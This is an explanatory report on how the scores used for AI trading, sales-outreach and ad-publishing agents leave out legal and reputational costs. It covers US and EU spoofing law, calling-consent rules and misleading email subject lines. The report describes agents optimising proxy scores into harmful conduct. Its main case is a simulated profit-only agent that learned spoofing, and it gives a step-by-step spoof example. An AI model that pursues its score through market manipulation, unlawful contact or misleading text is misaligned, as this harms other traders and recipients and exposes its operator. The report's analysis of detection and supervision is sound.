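# Legal and reputational costs that the performance metrics of trading, outreach and publishing agents do not record

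## What do these agents optimise, and what does the score leave out?

In this report, an agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Firms and individuals now run agents to trade financial assets, contact potential customers and publish news or advertising. The operator is the person or firm that deploys an agent and sets its goal. The observed score is the number operators use to compare agents. For a trading agent, it is profit or risk-adjusted return; for an outreach agent, replies, booked meetings or sales; and for a publishing agent, clicks, reading time or shares. The score usually omits the later legal and reputational damage to the operator if the agent has manipulated a market, contacted people unlawfully, defamed someone or misled buyers, so an agent can raise its score by doing things that leave its operator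 worse off.

### Three deployments and their scores

In February and March 2026, the laboratory DX Research Group ran a 21-day trading tournament with real cryptocurrency. A large language model (a system trained to produce text) controlled each of 3,505 accounts, trading with its owner's money. About every five minutes, it could buy, sell or do nothing. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. They also observe that researchers mostly evaluate such agents by their place on a profit leaderboard, over periods of hours to days.

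Some leaderboards adjust for risk. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ranks agents partly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, and by maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a previous peak. These measures don't account for legal risk, because both are calculated from the trading account's returns. A fine that the operator pays from another account two years later changes neither. A manipulative strategy with small, steady gains would score very well on both.

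Salesforce's *100 Million Missed Opportunities Later, We Found a Better Way To Sell* gives unusually full figures for an outreach agent, which the software company built to follow up on sales enquiries that its staff had no time for. The agent writes a first email from what it knows about the person, sends another if they don't answer, and offers a meeting link to people who reply. Between July and 1 October it sent 156,000 emails, which brought 2,400 replies and 800 meetings. Salesforce (2026) describes a newer agent on its website in similar terms, citing a 6% conversion rate and more than 60 meetings a week.

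The email campaign's reply rate works out at about 1.5%. The other 153,600 emails count the same in a tally of replies, whether the recipient never saw the message, found it irritating or had legal grounds to complain. This limitation of the measure does not imply wrongdoing by Salesforce, whose agent follows opt-out preferences and discloses in each email that it comes from the company's agent product.

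Agent-run newsrooms are rarer. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes outlets in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States, with varying amounts of human review. At the Italian outlet, Redazione Zero, agents select, write, check and publish stories that no person reads first, according to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026), an Arabic account of interviews that the Reuters Institute published. Ryan Merket, the founder of the American outlet RuntimeWire, still decides what it publishes. In La Nación's interview *Ryan Merket*, he reports 118,000 visits a month. An outsider would judge such an outlet by its visits, but its software need not optimise for them. The clearer cases of optimisation in publishing come from advertising.

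### How a score comes to shape behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses experience to adjust an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The Canadian bank RBC uses RL in Aiden, a system that buys or sells a set quantity of shares for a client within a set time. According to RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research institute, Aiden's reward depends on the gap between the prices it achieves and the volume-weighted average market price over the period. Its possible actions range from trading immediately to withdrawing orders it has already placed. RBC trains Aiden in a simulator built from historical trading data. Such a simulator reproduces prices and orders, so an order placed in it cannot lead to an investigation unless someone adds a regulator. Nothing in RBC's description suggests that Aiden manipulates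 markets, but the reward it describes depends only on price.

Meta has done something similar with advertising text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, took pairs of past Facebook ads that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which wording had the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). They then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write text that the reward model rates highly. The full objective has three terms:

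predicted click performance − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length of the text)

where α and β are weights. The team added the length term because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Anyone can see that an ad is too long, and a program can count the words. Whether the ad is true has no term of its own. The drift penalty gives some indirect protection, since it holds the text near what the starting model would have written, and advertisers can edit or reject every suggestion. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) states its objective more barely still, as expected click-through rate alone.

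Jiang and colleagues concede that clicks are a proxy. Advertisers want purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data is too noisy to train on. Lawsuits are much rarer than purchases, so they would be even harder to train on.

A score can also shape behaviour when the agent itself learns nothing, because operators test variants and keep the winner. In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns people to two versions and compares the results. Meta's test of AdLlama covered 34,849 advertisers over ten weeks, and those who had the RL-trained model got click-through rates 6.7% higher than those who had its predecessor. Salesforce runs A/B tests on the prompts behind its sales emails. Suppose a marketer writes ten opening lines, and one happens to suggest a previous conversation that never took place. If that line draws the most replies, the marketer keeps it, without anyone having decided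 to mislead.

An operator can also state the target in the prompt. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a competition, begun in November 2025, in which language-model agents were told to maximise risk-adjusted returns by trading American shares with $10,000 each of simulated money. How closely an agent follows such an instruction depends on the system around it. Barton and colleagues found that in the 2026 tournament, the numerical sliders owners set overrode their written strategies. In the same laboratory's next system, the written strategy often overrode the slider for trading frequency. Whether an agent would follow an added instruction such as "stay within the law" presumably depends on the system too.

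*AI in Capital Markets*, an April 2026 factsheet from the Dutch financial-markets regulator (AFM), warns that self-learning models with narrow targets or weak guardrails can trade in manipulative ways that nobody intended. The factsheet is an exploratory risk assessment and does not count cases. It is firmer that a firm is responsible for the trading of any model it uses, however opaque the model is.

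### What the operator wants

Let S be the observed score, with any clicks or replies converted into money by the operator, and let C be the unrecorded cost, which is any legal or reputational loss that the agent's actions cause and that S does not include. E[ ] denotes an expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The operator wants a policy with a high E[S − C], but training, testing and prompting all push towards a high E[S].

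Now compare a cautious policy A with a bolder policy B. Write ΔS for the amount by which B raises the expected score and ΔC for the amount by which it raises the expected unrecorded cost. Selection on the score prefers B whenever ΔS is above zero. The operator should prefer B only when ΔS exceeds ΔC. The two disagree when

0 < ΔS < ΔC

Suppose agent A earns $100 a day with no hidden cost, while agent B earns $120 a day but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of doing something that eventually costs $50,000. B earns $20 a day more than A (ΔS), but its expected hidden cost is $50 a day higher (ΔC). A leaderboard that ranks agents by earnings would put B first, even though B leaves the operator $30 a day worse off than A on average.

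The inequality also shows when leaving C out of the score does no harm. If every policy had the same C, however large, choosing by S would still find the best one. The same would be true if careful behaviour also scored best, because ΔC would then be negative for the winning policy. Merket takes roughly this second view of news when he tells La Nación that a few minutes' lead is worth nothing if the story invents certainties. He may be right about his own readers, but in some markets less careful behaviour scores higher. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, found that a simulated trading agent with profit as its only goal learned spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before execution, usually to give a false picture of supply or demand.

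### What C contains, and whose loss it is

Legal costs are fines, damages, injunctions and the expense of a defence. An injunction that bars a firm from a line of business costs it whatever it would have earned there, and a firm incurs defence costs even when it wins. Reputational costs are the loss of customers, the loss of access to platforms (an exchange, an email provider, an advertising network) and a fall in the firm's value. Reputational loss here means only what the firm loses beyond fines and damages, so that the same money is not counted twice. Either kind of cost can occur without the other. Lawful emails can annoy customers into leaving, and a firm can settle a claim that its customers never hear about.

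The operator bears all of these costs. Harm to other people is separate and can be far larger than the operator's gain. In Byrd's simulation, the unconstrained agent made about $62,000 on average, while the high-frequency traders who relied on the order book (the public list of unfilled orders) lost about $757,000 on average. The agent's reward did not include these losses.

Harm to others becomes part of C only when the operator loses money because of it, for example through a court, a regulator or a customer who remembers it. If someone never finds a false article about herself, or cannot afford a lawyer, the harm she bears costs the publisher nothing. C can also exceed the harm, since a law that fixes a sum per unlawful message may charge the sender more than the recipient lost. Even an operator that maximised E[S − C] perfectly would have no financial reason to avoid harms that cost it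 nothing. The objective would need a further term to account for them.

### Why ordinary safeguards fit these failures badly

Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep a learning agent away from disasters, usually by altering the reward or restricting what the agent may try. A designer can penalise a trading agent for volatile returns, or forbid a walking robot any movement that would tip it over. Byrd argues that these methods work for consequences the designer can measure immediately, but are poorly suited to failures that are hard to define or detect, arise from a sequence of individually acceptable actions, or lie outside the task. His one example, the breach of a financial regulation, has all three features. Failures in outreach and publishing, which he does not discuss, seem to have them as well.

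Misconduct by these agents can be hard to define and detect. Honest traders routinely cancel orders, and the American definition of spoofing depends on whether the trader intended to cancel from the start. In outreach, a recipient who answers "not now, thanks" may or may not be asking the sender to stop, and a program has to decide which before it schedules the next email. A false sentence about a real person can match a true one in grammar, tone and length, so telling them apart requires facts that the text does not contain.

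Harmful sequences are even harder to catch, because a filter that checks one action at a time will pass every step. Byrd gives an example with eight actions. An agent buys shares, places three offers to buy more at slightly below the best current bid, sells its shares once the apparent demand has lifted the price, and cancels the three offers. This is spoofing, but the same eight actions in a different order are unremarkable trading. A sales email and one polite reminder are also ordinary, but a fifteenth reminder with the same polite wording may amount to harassment. In publishing, an article can report that a treasurer resigned on Monday and that auditors found money missing on Tuesday. Both statements may be accurate, but readers will still infer an accusation that the article never makes.

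These legal and reputational costs fall outside the tasks the agents are given. The trading agent Aiden's job is to get a good price, and that job does not cover what other traders come to believe about demand. An outreach agent's count of meetings is the same whether or not the people who declined had agreed to be contacted. A publisher counts readers' clicks, and the person a story damages is rarely one of those readers.

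Many of these harms leave traces, some of them strong. Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from the order and direction of an agent's actions. On sequences it had not seen before, it missed one of roughly 17,000 spoofing examples and raised 36 false alarms. This was an easy version of the problem, because Byrd had programmed the spoofer himself and the data identified every trader. Public market data are anonymous, so an outsider could not reconstruct the sequences, but an operator has its own agent's order log. Outreach leaves unsubscribe requests and spam complaints. Redazione Zero invites readers to object to its stories and promises an answer within 48 hours, and its publisher decides on corrections himself. Arab48 reports that he has also barred his agents from covering crime and the courts and from giving medical advice, which looks like an attempt to limit C by rule,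 outside any score.

C is a cost that does not enter the score, even if it leaves evidence elsewhere. An operator can have that evidence for months in an order log, an unsubscribe list or a complaints inbox while the agent's score keeps rising.

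## When does a trading agent's order placement break the law?

Under American futures law, whether a cancelled order is illegal depends on what the trader intended when placing it. European law puts more weight on the impression an order gives to other traders. The difference matters for an agent that learns from profit, because it can arrive at a manipulative sequence of orders that nobody planned.

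### A spoof, step by step

A limit order is an instruction to buy (a bid) or sell (an offer) a set quantity at a stated price or better. Unfilled orders wait in the order book. Traders watch the quantities on each side because having far more bids than offers suggests that the price will rise, but they can't see who placed an order or why.

Suppose the order book for a share looks like this:

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Offer price | Shares for sale |
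|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 400 | $100.02 | 1,000 |
| $99.99 | 600 | $100.03 | 600 |
| $99.98 | 500 | $100.04 | 400 |

The spoofing program that Byrd wrote for his simulation followed five steps. With invented numbers, they go as follows:

1. The agent buys 500 shares at $100.02. The book now holds bids for 1,500 shares and offers of 1,500.
2. It bids for 5,000 shares at $99.99 and another 5,000 at $99.98, just below the best bid. The book now shows 11,500 shares wanted against 1,500 for sale.
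3. Other traders take this for strong demand. Some buy the remaining offers and others raise their bids, until the best bid is $100.08.
4. The agent moves its large bids up to $100.07 and $100.06. They stay close enough to the best bid to look serious, but other people's bids are still ahead of them.
5. It sells its 500 shares at $100.08 and cancels the bids for 10,000.

The agent has made $30 before fees. If the best bid then drops back to $100.00, whoever bought those 500 shares would lose $40 by reselling them at that price.

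The large bids are risky because someone could fill them before the agent cancels. If someone had sold 6,000 shares at once during step 2, the sale would have filled the 1,000 shares of bids ahead of the agent's and then the agent's whole order at $99.99. The agent would have owned half a million dollars' worth of stock that it was not trying to buy. A spoofer therefore has to cancel quickly, and has to repeat the trick many times to earn much.

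### The American rule

Section 4c(a)(5) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and swaps, has prohibited three disruptive practices since the Dodd-Frank Act amended the statute in 2010. Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015) sets them out. The first is to "violate" bids or offers, which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. The second is intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period. The third is spoofing, which the Act defines by the trader's "intent to cancel" an order before execution.

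The three clauses are worded differently on the trader's state of mind, which matters for software. Kluchenek (2013), in *Deterring Disruption*, reads the clause on violating bids or offers as strict liability, meaning that a trader can break it without a guilty state of mind. He notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the Act, reads it the same way. The closing-period clause covers recklessness, while the spoofing clause mentions only intent. Given these differences, Congress evidently chose to require intent for spoofing.

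The CFTC confirmed this reading in its interpretive guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Byrd quotes the agency's statement that reckless trading "will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation", and infers that an agent's inadvertent spoofing may not currently be an offence. The first spoofing case, against Panther Energy Trading, followed in July 2013. According to Mondaq's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case*, the CFTC now has to prove only "some degree" of intent to cancel, a much lower burden than before, though accidents still fall outside the rule.

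Other American rules are broader. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, cites a CFTC regulation that prohibits intentional or reckless use of a manipulative device. This regulation might apply where the spoofing clause does not, because an operator who watched an agent spoof in testing and deployed it anyway looks at least reckless. The lawyers are doubtful even about this regulation, because it still presupposes a person who can have the required state of mind.

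The worked example used shares, which come under securities law. The main provision used against manipulation there is Rule 10b-5, a general prohibition of fraud in securities trading. Courts disagree about how it applies to people who move a price through real trades without lying. Some require a further unlawful act, while others treat manipulative intent as enough. *Gaming The System* (Leder, 2023) argues that intent is enough. Critics object that two people could then make identical trades and only one of them would be breaking the law.

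### The JPMorgan case

The largest spoofing case shows how the law treats intent when people place the orders. In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle allegations that its traders had spoofed precious-metals and Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. Byrd describes the sum as a record for the CFTC, which filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases that year.

Litigation against individuals went on for years afterwards. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* (2025) reports the appeal of three former JPMorgan commodities traders. They argued that their orders had not misrepresented any essential element of the bargain, because anyone who traded against those orders would have got exactly the price and quantity displayed. In August 2025, when some of the bank's trades were 17 years old, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected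 the argument and held that spoofing is fraud.

A bank has no mind of its own, so the law attributes its employees' actions and intentions to it. When a learning agent places the orders, there may be no employee intention behind them to attribute to the bank.

### The European rule

Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) defines manipulation partly by effect. It includes any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. It also expressly covers orders that algorithms place and cancel. Traders have a defence if they can show both that they had a legitimate reason and that they followed a market practice the regulator has accepted.

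In the example above, bids for 10,000 unwanted shares gave a misleading signal of demand. A European regulator could establish that from the order log and the market's reaction, without considering anyone's intent. A companion directive requires member states to treat market manipulation as a crime when it is serious and intentional. A firm whose agent learned to spoof by itself could therefore face an administrative fine in Europe, but a prison sentence for its staff would require proof of intent.

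The AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, suggests that the words "any other behaviour" may need to be read even more broadly. In the full report behind its April 2026 factsheet, it considers someone who distorts prices without placing a deceptive order, by planting false posts on a forum that trading models read.

### Can a learned policy intend to cancel?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks actions that score well. AFM describes how such an agent could start spoofing because it finds that entering buy orders improves its selling price, without ever assessing whether the orders mislead anyone. Byrd's simulated agent learned to spoof in much this way.

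It is tempting to look for intent in the cancellation rate. If a policy cancels 98% of its large bids, it "plans" to cancel them in some sense. But a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, may cancel just as often, because it has to update its quotes whenever the market moves. A better question is what makes the order worth placing. Roughly,

value of an order = (chance of a fill × gain if filled) + gain from other traders' reactions

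The first term is positive for an honest bid because the trader wants the shares at that price. It is negative for the 10,000-share order in the example, so only the second term makes that order worthwhile. An operator could check this by running the agent in a simulator where other traders cannot see its orders. A market maker's policy would still place its bids there, but a spoofing policy would stop placing its orders once it had adapted to the simulated market.

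Such a test shows what an order is for, which is close to what people usually mean by the intention behind it. It would not settle the legal question, because the Act applies to "any person" and software is not a person. Even if a court accepted that an agent's policy intends to cancel an order, the court would still need a reason to attribute that intention to the operator.

Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, discussed this difficulty in a series of five articles. In the June 2026 instalment on manipulation (Davis Polk, *Agentic AI and securities law*, 2026), he argues that the doctrine has always assumed an actor who means to mislead the market, and that agentic AI directly threatens this assumption. A week earlier, he wrote that securities enforcement depends on establishing who decided what, and why. In his closing article in July, he asks Congress to act promptly so that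 regulators do not work out the rules case by case, as they did with cryptocurrency.

### Inferring intent from the design

Courts have already found intent behind automated orders. In one case, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, once the small orders had filled, or as soon as any large order filled. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that Coscia ran this strategy tens of thousands of times in under three months and made $1.4 million, which works out to at most about $140 each time.

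The Seventh Circuit upheld Coscia's conviction in August 2017, and Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) gives his sentence as 36 months in prison. The judges reasoned that his trading program's cancellation rules, taken together, clearly showed that he intended to cancel his orders. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017), the programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified for the prosecution that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

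The approach is easy to apply to an operator who tells a language model to make demand look stronger than it is, since the prompt would serve as evidence in place of Park's testimony. An agent that learned from profit alone is a harder case because nobody wrote its cancellation rules, and its only instruction was to make money, the same instruction every honest trading program is given.

An operator's knowledge of what the agent is doing could help establish intent. If a compliance officer shows the operator a month of large bids, all cancelled within seconds of a sale on the other side, and the operator leaves the agent running, a court could reasonably infer that the operator now intends what the agent does. The inference is weak if the operator has not seen the pattern. A law that requires intent but imposes no duty to monitor therefore gives operators a reason not to look at their own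 logs.

### Holding the firm responsible for supervision

A duty to supervise removes a firm's incentive to avoid learning what its agent does. The regulator asks whether the firm tested the agent, monitored it and could stop it, and doesn't have to determine what the agent intended. American futures law already requires registered firms to supervise their trading diligently. According to LexBlog, the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, although it's unclear how those precedents apply to a system that places and withdraws orders on its own logic. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms in an advisory letter that existing duties cover AI, but the letter did not explain how the intent requirement applies to autonomous systems.

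AFM favours this approach and gives it the most detail. It proposes that every agent able to submit, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status. Firms would also keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions. AFM proposes these records because a safeguard that works at launch may not last. Harmful behaviour can persist after a designer adds integrity constraints to the objective, and later training can weaken those constraints. A firm would have to show that its safeguards still work after each round of retraining.

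These proposals mostly concern future trading. AFM finds that fully autonomous trading by agents is not yet widespread in capital markets, where people usually still approve and govern models' actions.

Supervision duties fit banks and trading firms better than private individuals. The American broker Robinhood now lets customers connect an AI agent to a separate trading account. Customers can review each order beforehand or let the agent trade without approval, and Robinhood's terms make them responsible for its trades either way. According to LexBlog, the terms suggest that this responsibility extends to any civil or criminal violation by the agent. A contract can determine whether Robinhood or the customer bears a loss, but it can't create intent that the customer never had. Someone who has switched off approvals and never sees the orders is very far from having Coscia's intent, and he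 has no compliance department for a regulator to inspect.

### Judging orders by their effects

A further option is to drop intent and judge orders by their effect on the market. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a doctoral thesis on EU law, distinguishes four situations: AI as the victim of manipulation, unintended consequences of the traditional kind, conscious misuse by people, and autonomous misconduct by the AI. Intent tests work for conscious misuse, but Azzutti argues that learning agents can manipulate markets regardless of what any human intended, and he finds gaps even in the EU framework. He proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and several layers of criminal and administrative liability.

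An effects test suits learning agents because the evidence is in the order log and an operator gains nothing by staying ignorant. But many lawful trades also harm someone. AFM gives the example of an algorithm that learns to recognise when a pension fund is making a large purchase and buys ahead of it. The fund pays more, yet the algorithm has used no inside information and sent no false signal. Anyone who defines manipulation by harm has to decide whether this counts, and counting it would make much ordinary short-term trading unlawful.

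### The case for keeping an intent test

The best argument for requiring intent is that an honest cancellation can look like spoofing. Suppose a market maker bids for 5,000 shares at $99.99 and is willing to buy them. Other traders see the bid and raise their own. Bad news then arrives, and the market maker cancels. An observer sees a large bid, a rise in price and a cancellation, as in a spoof. If the law punished that pattern regardless of intent, market makers would quote smaller quantities or charge more for the risk, and ordinary investors would get worse prices.

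Coscia argued on appeal that the spoofing ban was unconstitutionally vague, and traders had complained that it could catch legitimate strategies. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the court distinguished spoofing from lawful orders, which may come with conditions for cancelling them provided the trader designed them to trade under other conditions. The ban's intent requirement makes this distinction possible.

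The argument for requiring intent is strongest where the penalty is prison, since it's hard to justify jailing someone for a strategy they neither chose nor knew about. It is weaker for fines on firms, which can test their agents and read their own logs. European law already requires intent for the crime, while the administrative offence depends mainly on effects. This approach seems better suited to learning agents than the American spoofing clause, as long as regulators accept ordinary market making as a legitimate reason to cancel orders.

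### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have spoken publicly about AI but have left legal questions about it open. Corso (2025), in *SEC Focused On 'Rooting Out' AI Abuse, Agency Atty Says*, reports that attorneys from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told a California audience in May 2025 that the agency was pursuing misuse of AI by brokers and listed companies. They were also trying to counter the impression that its enforcement arm had gone silent. According to LexBlog, as of July 2026 the CFTC had not yet issued guidance or brought cases that would show when a firm or person is directly liable for an autonomous agent's trades.

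EU rules require every firm that trades algorithmically to assess its systems, algorithms and controls once a year. The Dutch regulator, AFM, said it would request the resulting validation reports from a number of investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026) reports that this year's assessments focus on AI and machine learning, on what counts as an algorithm, and on controls over clients who trade through a firm's own market connection. A Dutch firm may therefore have to explain its agent's behaviour to the regulator before anyone has accused it of manipulation.

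## What can unsolicited outreach cost beyond a low reply rate?

The American ban on spoofing depends on what the trader intended, but liability for unsolicited calls and emails mostly depends on what the sender sent, to whom, and with what permission. It therefore matters much less whether a person or an agent chose the recipients. Some of these laws also set a fixed sum for each unlawful message, so an agent that contacts 50,000 people can make its operator liable 50,000 times over. A message that gets no reply can add as much to that liability as one that leads to a sale, even though it adds nothing to the agent's score.

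### What the main laws require

Two federal laws cover most outreach in the United States: the CAN-SPAM Act for commercial email and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) for automated calls. The table compares them with the rules in Canada and Europe. The figure for email comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces CAN-SPAM, and the figures for calls come from Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls*. The Canadian maximum comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and the maximum under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, comes from the security company Adaptive Security.

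| Law | What it covers | What the sender needs | Cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act (US) | Commercial email | Honest sender details and subject line, a postal address, a working opt-out | Up to $53,088 per email |
| TCPA (US) | Calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice | Consent before the call | $500 per call, up to $1,500 if wilful |
| Canada's anti-spam law | Commercial email and texts | Express or implied consent, sender details, an unsubscribe option | Up to $10 million per violation |
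| EU and UK rules | Marketing email to individuals | Consent, with an exception for a firm's own customers | Up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover under the GDPR |

The TCPA's $500 per call is probably a greater danger to most operators than CAN-SPAM's maximum of $53,088 per email, because anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue, and a lawyer can combine thousands of recipients into one class action. According to PolicyRisk's *CAN-SPAM Act & Commercial Email Regulation*, only government agencies and internet providers can sue under CAN-SPAM. Adaptive Security describes the $2.95 million that the FTC obtained from the security-camera company Verkada in 2024 as a record, but it equals the current maximum penalty for only about 56 emails.

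CAN-SPAM allows a firm to email strangers without permission, including people at other businesses, as long as it identifies itself honestly and stops when they ask. The second requirement is harder for an agent to meet. The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out request, and can't require the recipient to do more than send a reply or visit a single web page to make one. If people opt out by reply, the agent has to recognise each refusal, and a metric that simply counts replies would record those refusals as successes.

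In Canada and Europe, the sender generally needs consent before the first email. An American sales agent that picks recipients by their predicted interest could therefore email someone in Ohio lawfully and break the law by sending the same message to someone in Ontario, unless its operator has told it to check. The Canadian and European figures are also maximums, and regulators decide how much to fine within them, so an operator can't estimate its liability by multiplying a fixed amount by the number of messages, as it can under the TCPA. Adaptive Security mentions a GDPR fine of more than €27 million against the telecoms company TIM.

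The FTC warns that both the company whose product an email promotes and the company that sends it may be liable, so hiring someone else to do the contacting doesn't remove the legal risk.

### Why an AI voice needs consent

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither term. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules under the Act. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (February 2024) confirms that voices generated by current AI count as artificial, because no person is speaking.

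The ruling also rejects the argument that a good enough voice agent is equivalent to a human caller. The FCC had already ruled in 2020 that the Act covers "soundboard" calls, even though an employee listens to the recipient and clicks on recorded phrases in response. It applied the same reasoning to AI.

Replacing a salesperson with a voice agent can change the legal status of a call even if the script stays the same. A salesperson who dials by hand and speaks to the person who answers is not using an artificial voice, although other restrictions, such as the national Do Not Call Registry, may still apply. A voice agent needs the recipient's prior consent, which the FCC's rules require in writing for sales calls. The agent must also identify the business at the start of the call and offer a way to stop further calls.

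In June 2025, the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's rulings in general. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued the healthcare company McKesson over faxed advertisements, which the TCPA also restricts. While the case was pending, an FCC order interpreted the Act as excluding faxes received through an online service. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025), the trial court treated the order as binding, which left McLaughlin with claims for 12 faxes, worth $6,000. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. It held that trial courts must interpret the statute for themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

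If a consumer sues a firm over AI calls, the firm can now ask the court to reject the FCC's 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial. I don't expect that argument to succeed, since a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

A federal appeals court also reached much the same view in 2023, in a decision that the FCC cites. The requirement of written consent is more open to legal challenge, because the Act mentions only "prior express consent" and the FCC added the rule that it must be in writing. Striking down that rule could help a firm whose customers agreed by phone, but not a firm that never asked for consent.

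The decision can also hurt firms. The FCC order in McLaughlin's case had favoured the defendant, and plaintiffs can now contest any FCC interpretation that a firm relies on to keep its calls lawful.

### Fifty thousand calls

Suppose a firm gives a voice agent a purchased list of 50,000 mobile numbers. Nobody on the list has agreed to the calls. Each call costs 10 cents, one call in 200 produces a sale, and each sale brings in $200 of profit before the cost of calling.

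| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from sales | 250 × $200 | $50,000 |
| Cost of calls | 50,000 × $0.10 | −$5,000 |
| **Observed score** | | **$45,000** |
| Statutory damages | 50,000 × $500 | $25 million |
| Statutory damages if wilful | 50,000 × $1,500 | $75 million |

Statutory damages are a sum per violation that the law fixes in advance, and the recipient doesn't have to prove any loss. In this example, even if all 50,000 people bought something, the firm would make just under $10 million and could owe $25 million, so a better sales pitch could not cover the potential damages.

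The campaign is worth running only if the firm is very unlikely to have to pay damages. With damages of $25 million, the expected loss exceeds the $45,000 profit once the chance of paying is above 0.18%. Firms often settle for much less. If this one could settle for $1 million, or $20 per call, the break-even chance would rise to 4.5%, which a firm that has called 50,000 strangers could still easily exceed.

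The firm may see no sign of trouble for a long time. One annoyed person has a claim for $500, which is rarely worth a lawyer's time, and it would take 90 such claims to use up the profit. A single class action raises the sum at stake from hundreds of dollars to millions. According to the law blog TCPAWorld's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS*, plaintiffs can sue over violations from the previous four years. A firm that repeats the campaign every month for a year would record twelve good results and $540,000 in profit, but its potential liability would be $300 million.

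A class action can proceed only if the court agrees that the recipients' claims are similar enough to decide together. Defendants often argue that they aren't, because some recipients consented and others didn't. That argument is difficult for a firm that called everyone on one purchased list and has no record of anyone's consent. The agent's call log would also give the plaintiffs every number called and the time of each call.

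### Two complaints

A lawsuit filed in federal court on 24 February 2026 against the Michigan lender Mortgage One Funding alleges conduct much like that in the example. The plaintiffs say that the lender, or telemarketers working for it, called people's mobile phones without written consent, using an artificial or prerecorded voice to sell refinancing. They say total damages may exceed $5 million, which corresponds to 10,000 calls at the minimum rate. When Inman reported on the case that month, Mortgage One had not publicly responded, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

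In December 2025, William Lowry, a consumer in Virginia, sued two technology suppliers, OpenAI and Twilio, over marketing texts from a firm called Fresh Start Group. Twilio provides phone numbers and messaging services to businesses. Lowry wants to represent everyone in the United States who received a marketing message generated on OpenAI's platform while their number was on the Do Not Call Registry, if OpenAI had no consent to send it.

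A TCPAWorld blogger puts the theoretical exposure at more than a trillion dollars, based on his own guess at how many calls and texts rely on OpenAI's models. He expects a class that broad to fail, and he sees "massive hurdles" to holding OpenAI liable at all unless Lowry can show that the company knew or should have known about the unlawful messages. The complaint was new and untested at the end of December 2025. Even if it fails, the operator that chose to send the messages remains the more obvious defendant.

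### A subject line that wins the test

Email agents can also create liability through their choice of words. Suppose an agent tests two subject lines for a clothing sale. "50% off this week" gets 18% of recipients to open the email, while "50% off ends tonight" gets 24%, so the agent sends the second to everyone. The sale goes well and the shop extends it until Sunday. The extension makes the subject line false, but the open rate does not reflect this.

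Two shoppers in Washington State, Roxann Brown and Michelle Smith, sued the clothing retailer Old Navy over the subject lines of its marketing emails. They allege that Old Navy announced the end of a 50% discount but kept offering it, and extended "today only" promotions beyond the day. Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act, passed in 1998, prohibits false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email to a state resident. A federal court asked the state's Supreme Court whether the law prohibits any false information in the subject line, or only information that hides that the email is an advertisement.

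The state court chose the broader reading in April 2025, in *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (González, 2025). The majority opinion explains that a recipient can claim $500 without having lost anything, because receiving the email is itself the injury. Exaggeration remains lawful, so a shop can promise the "Best Deals of the Year" even if it offers better ones later that year. But claims about a promotion's price, terms or duration are statements of fact and must be true. Old Navy objected that this could expose firms to claims for billions of dollars. The majority answered that Old Navy would face such claims only if it broke the law.

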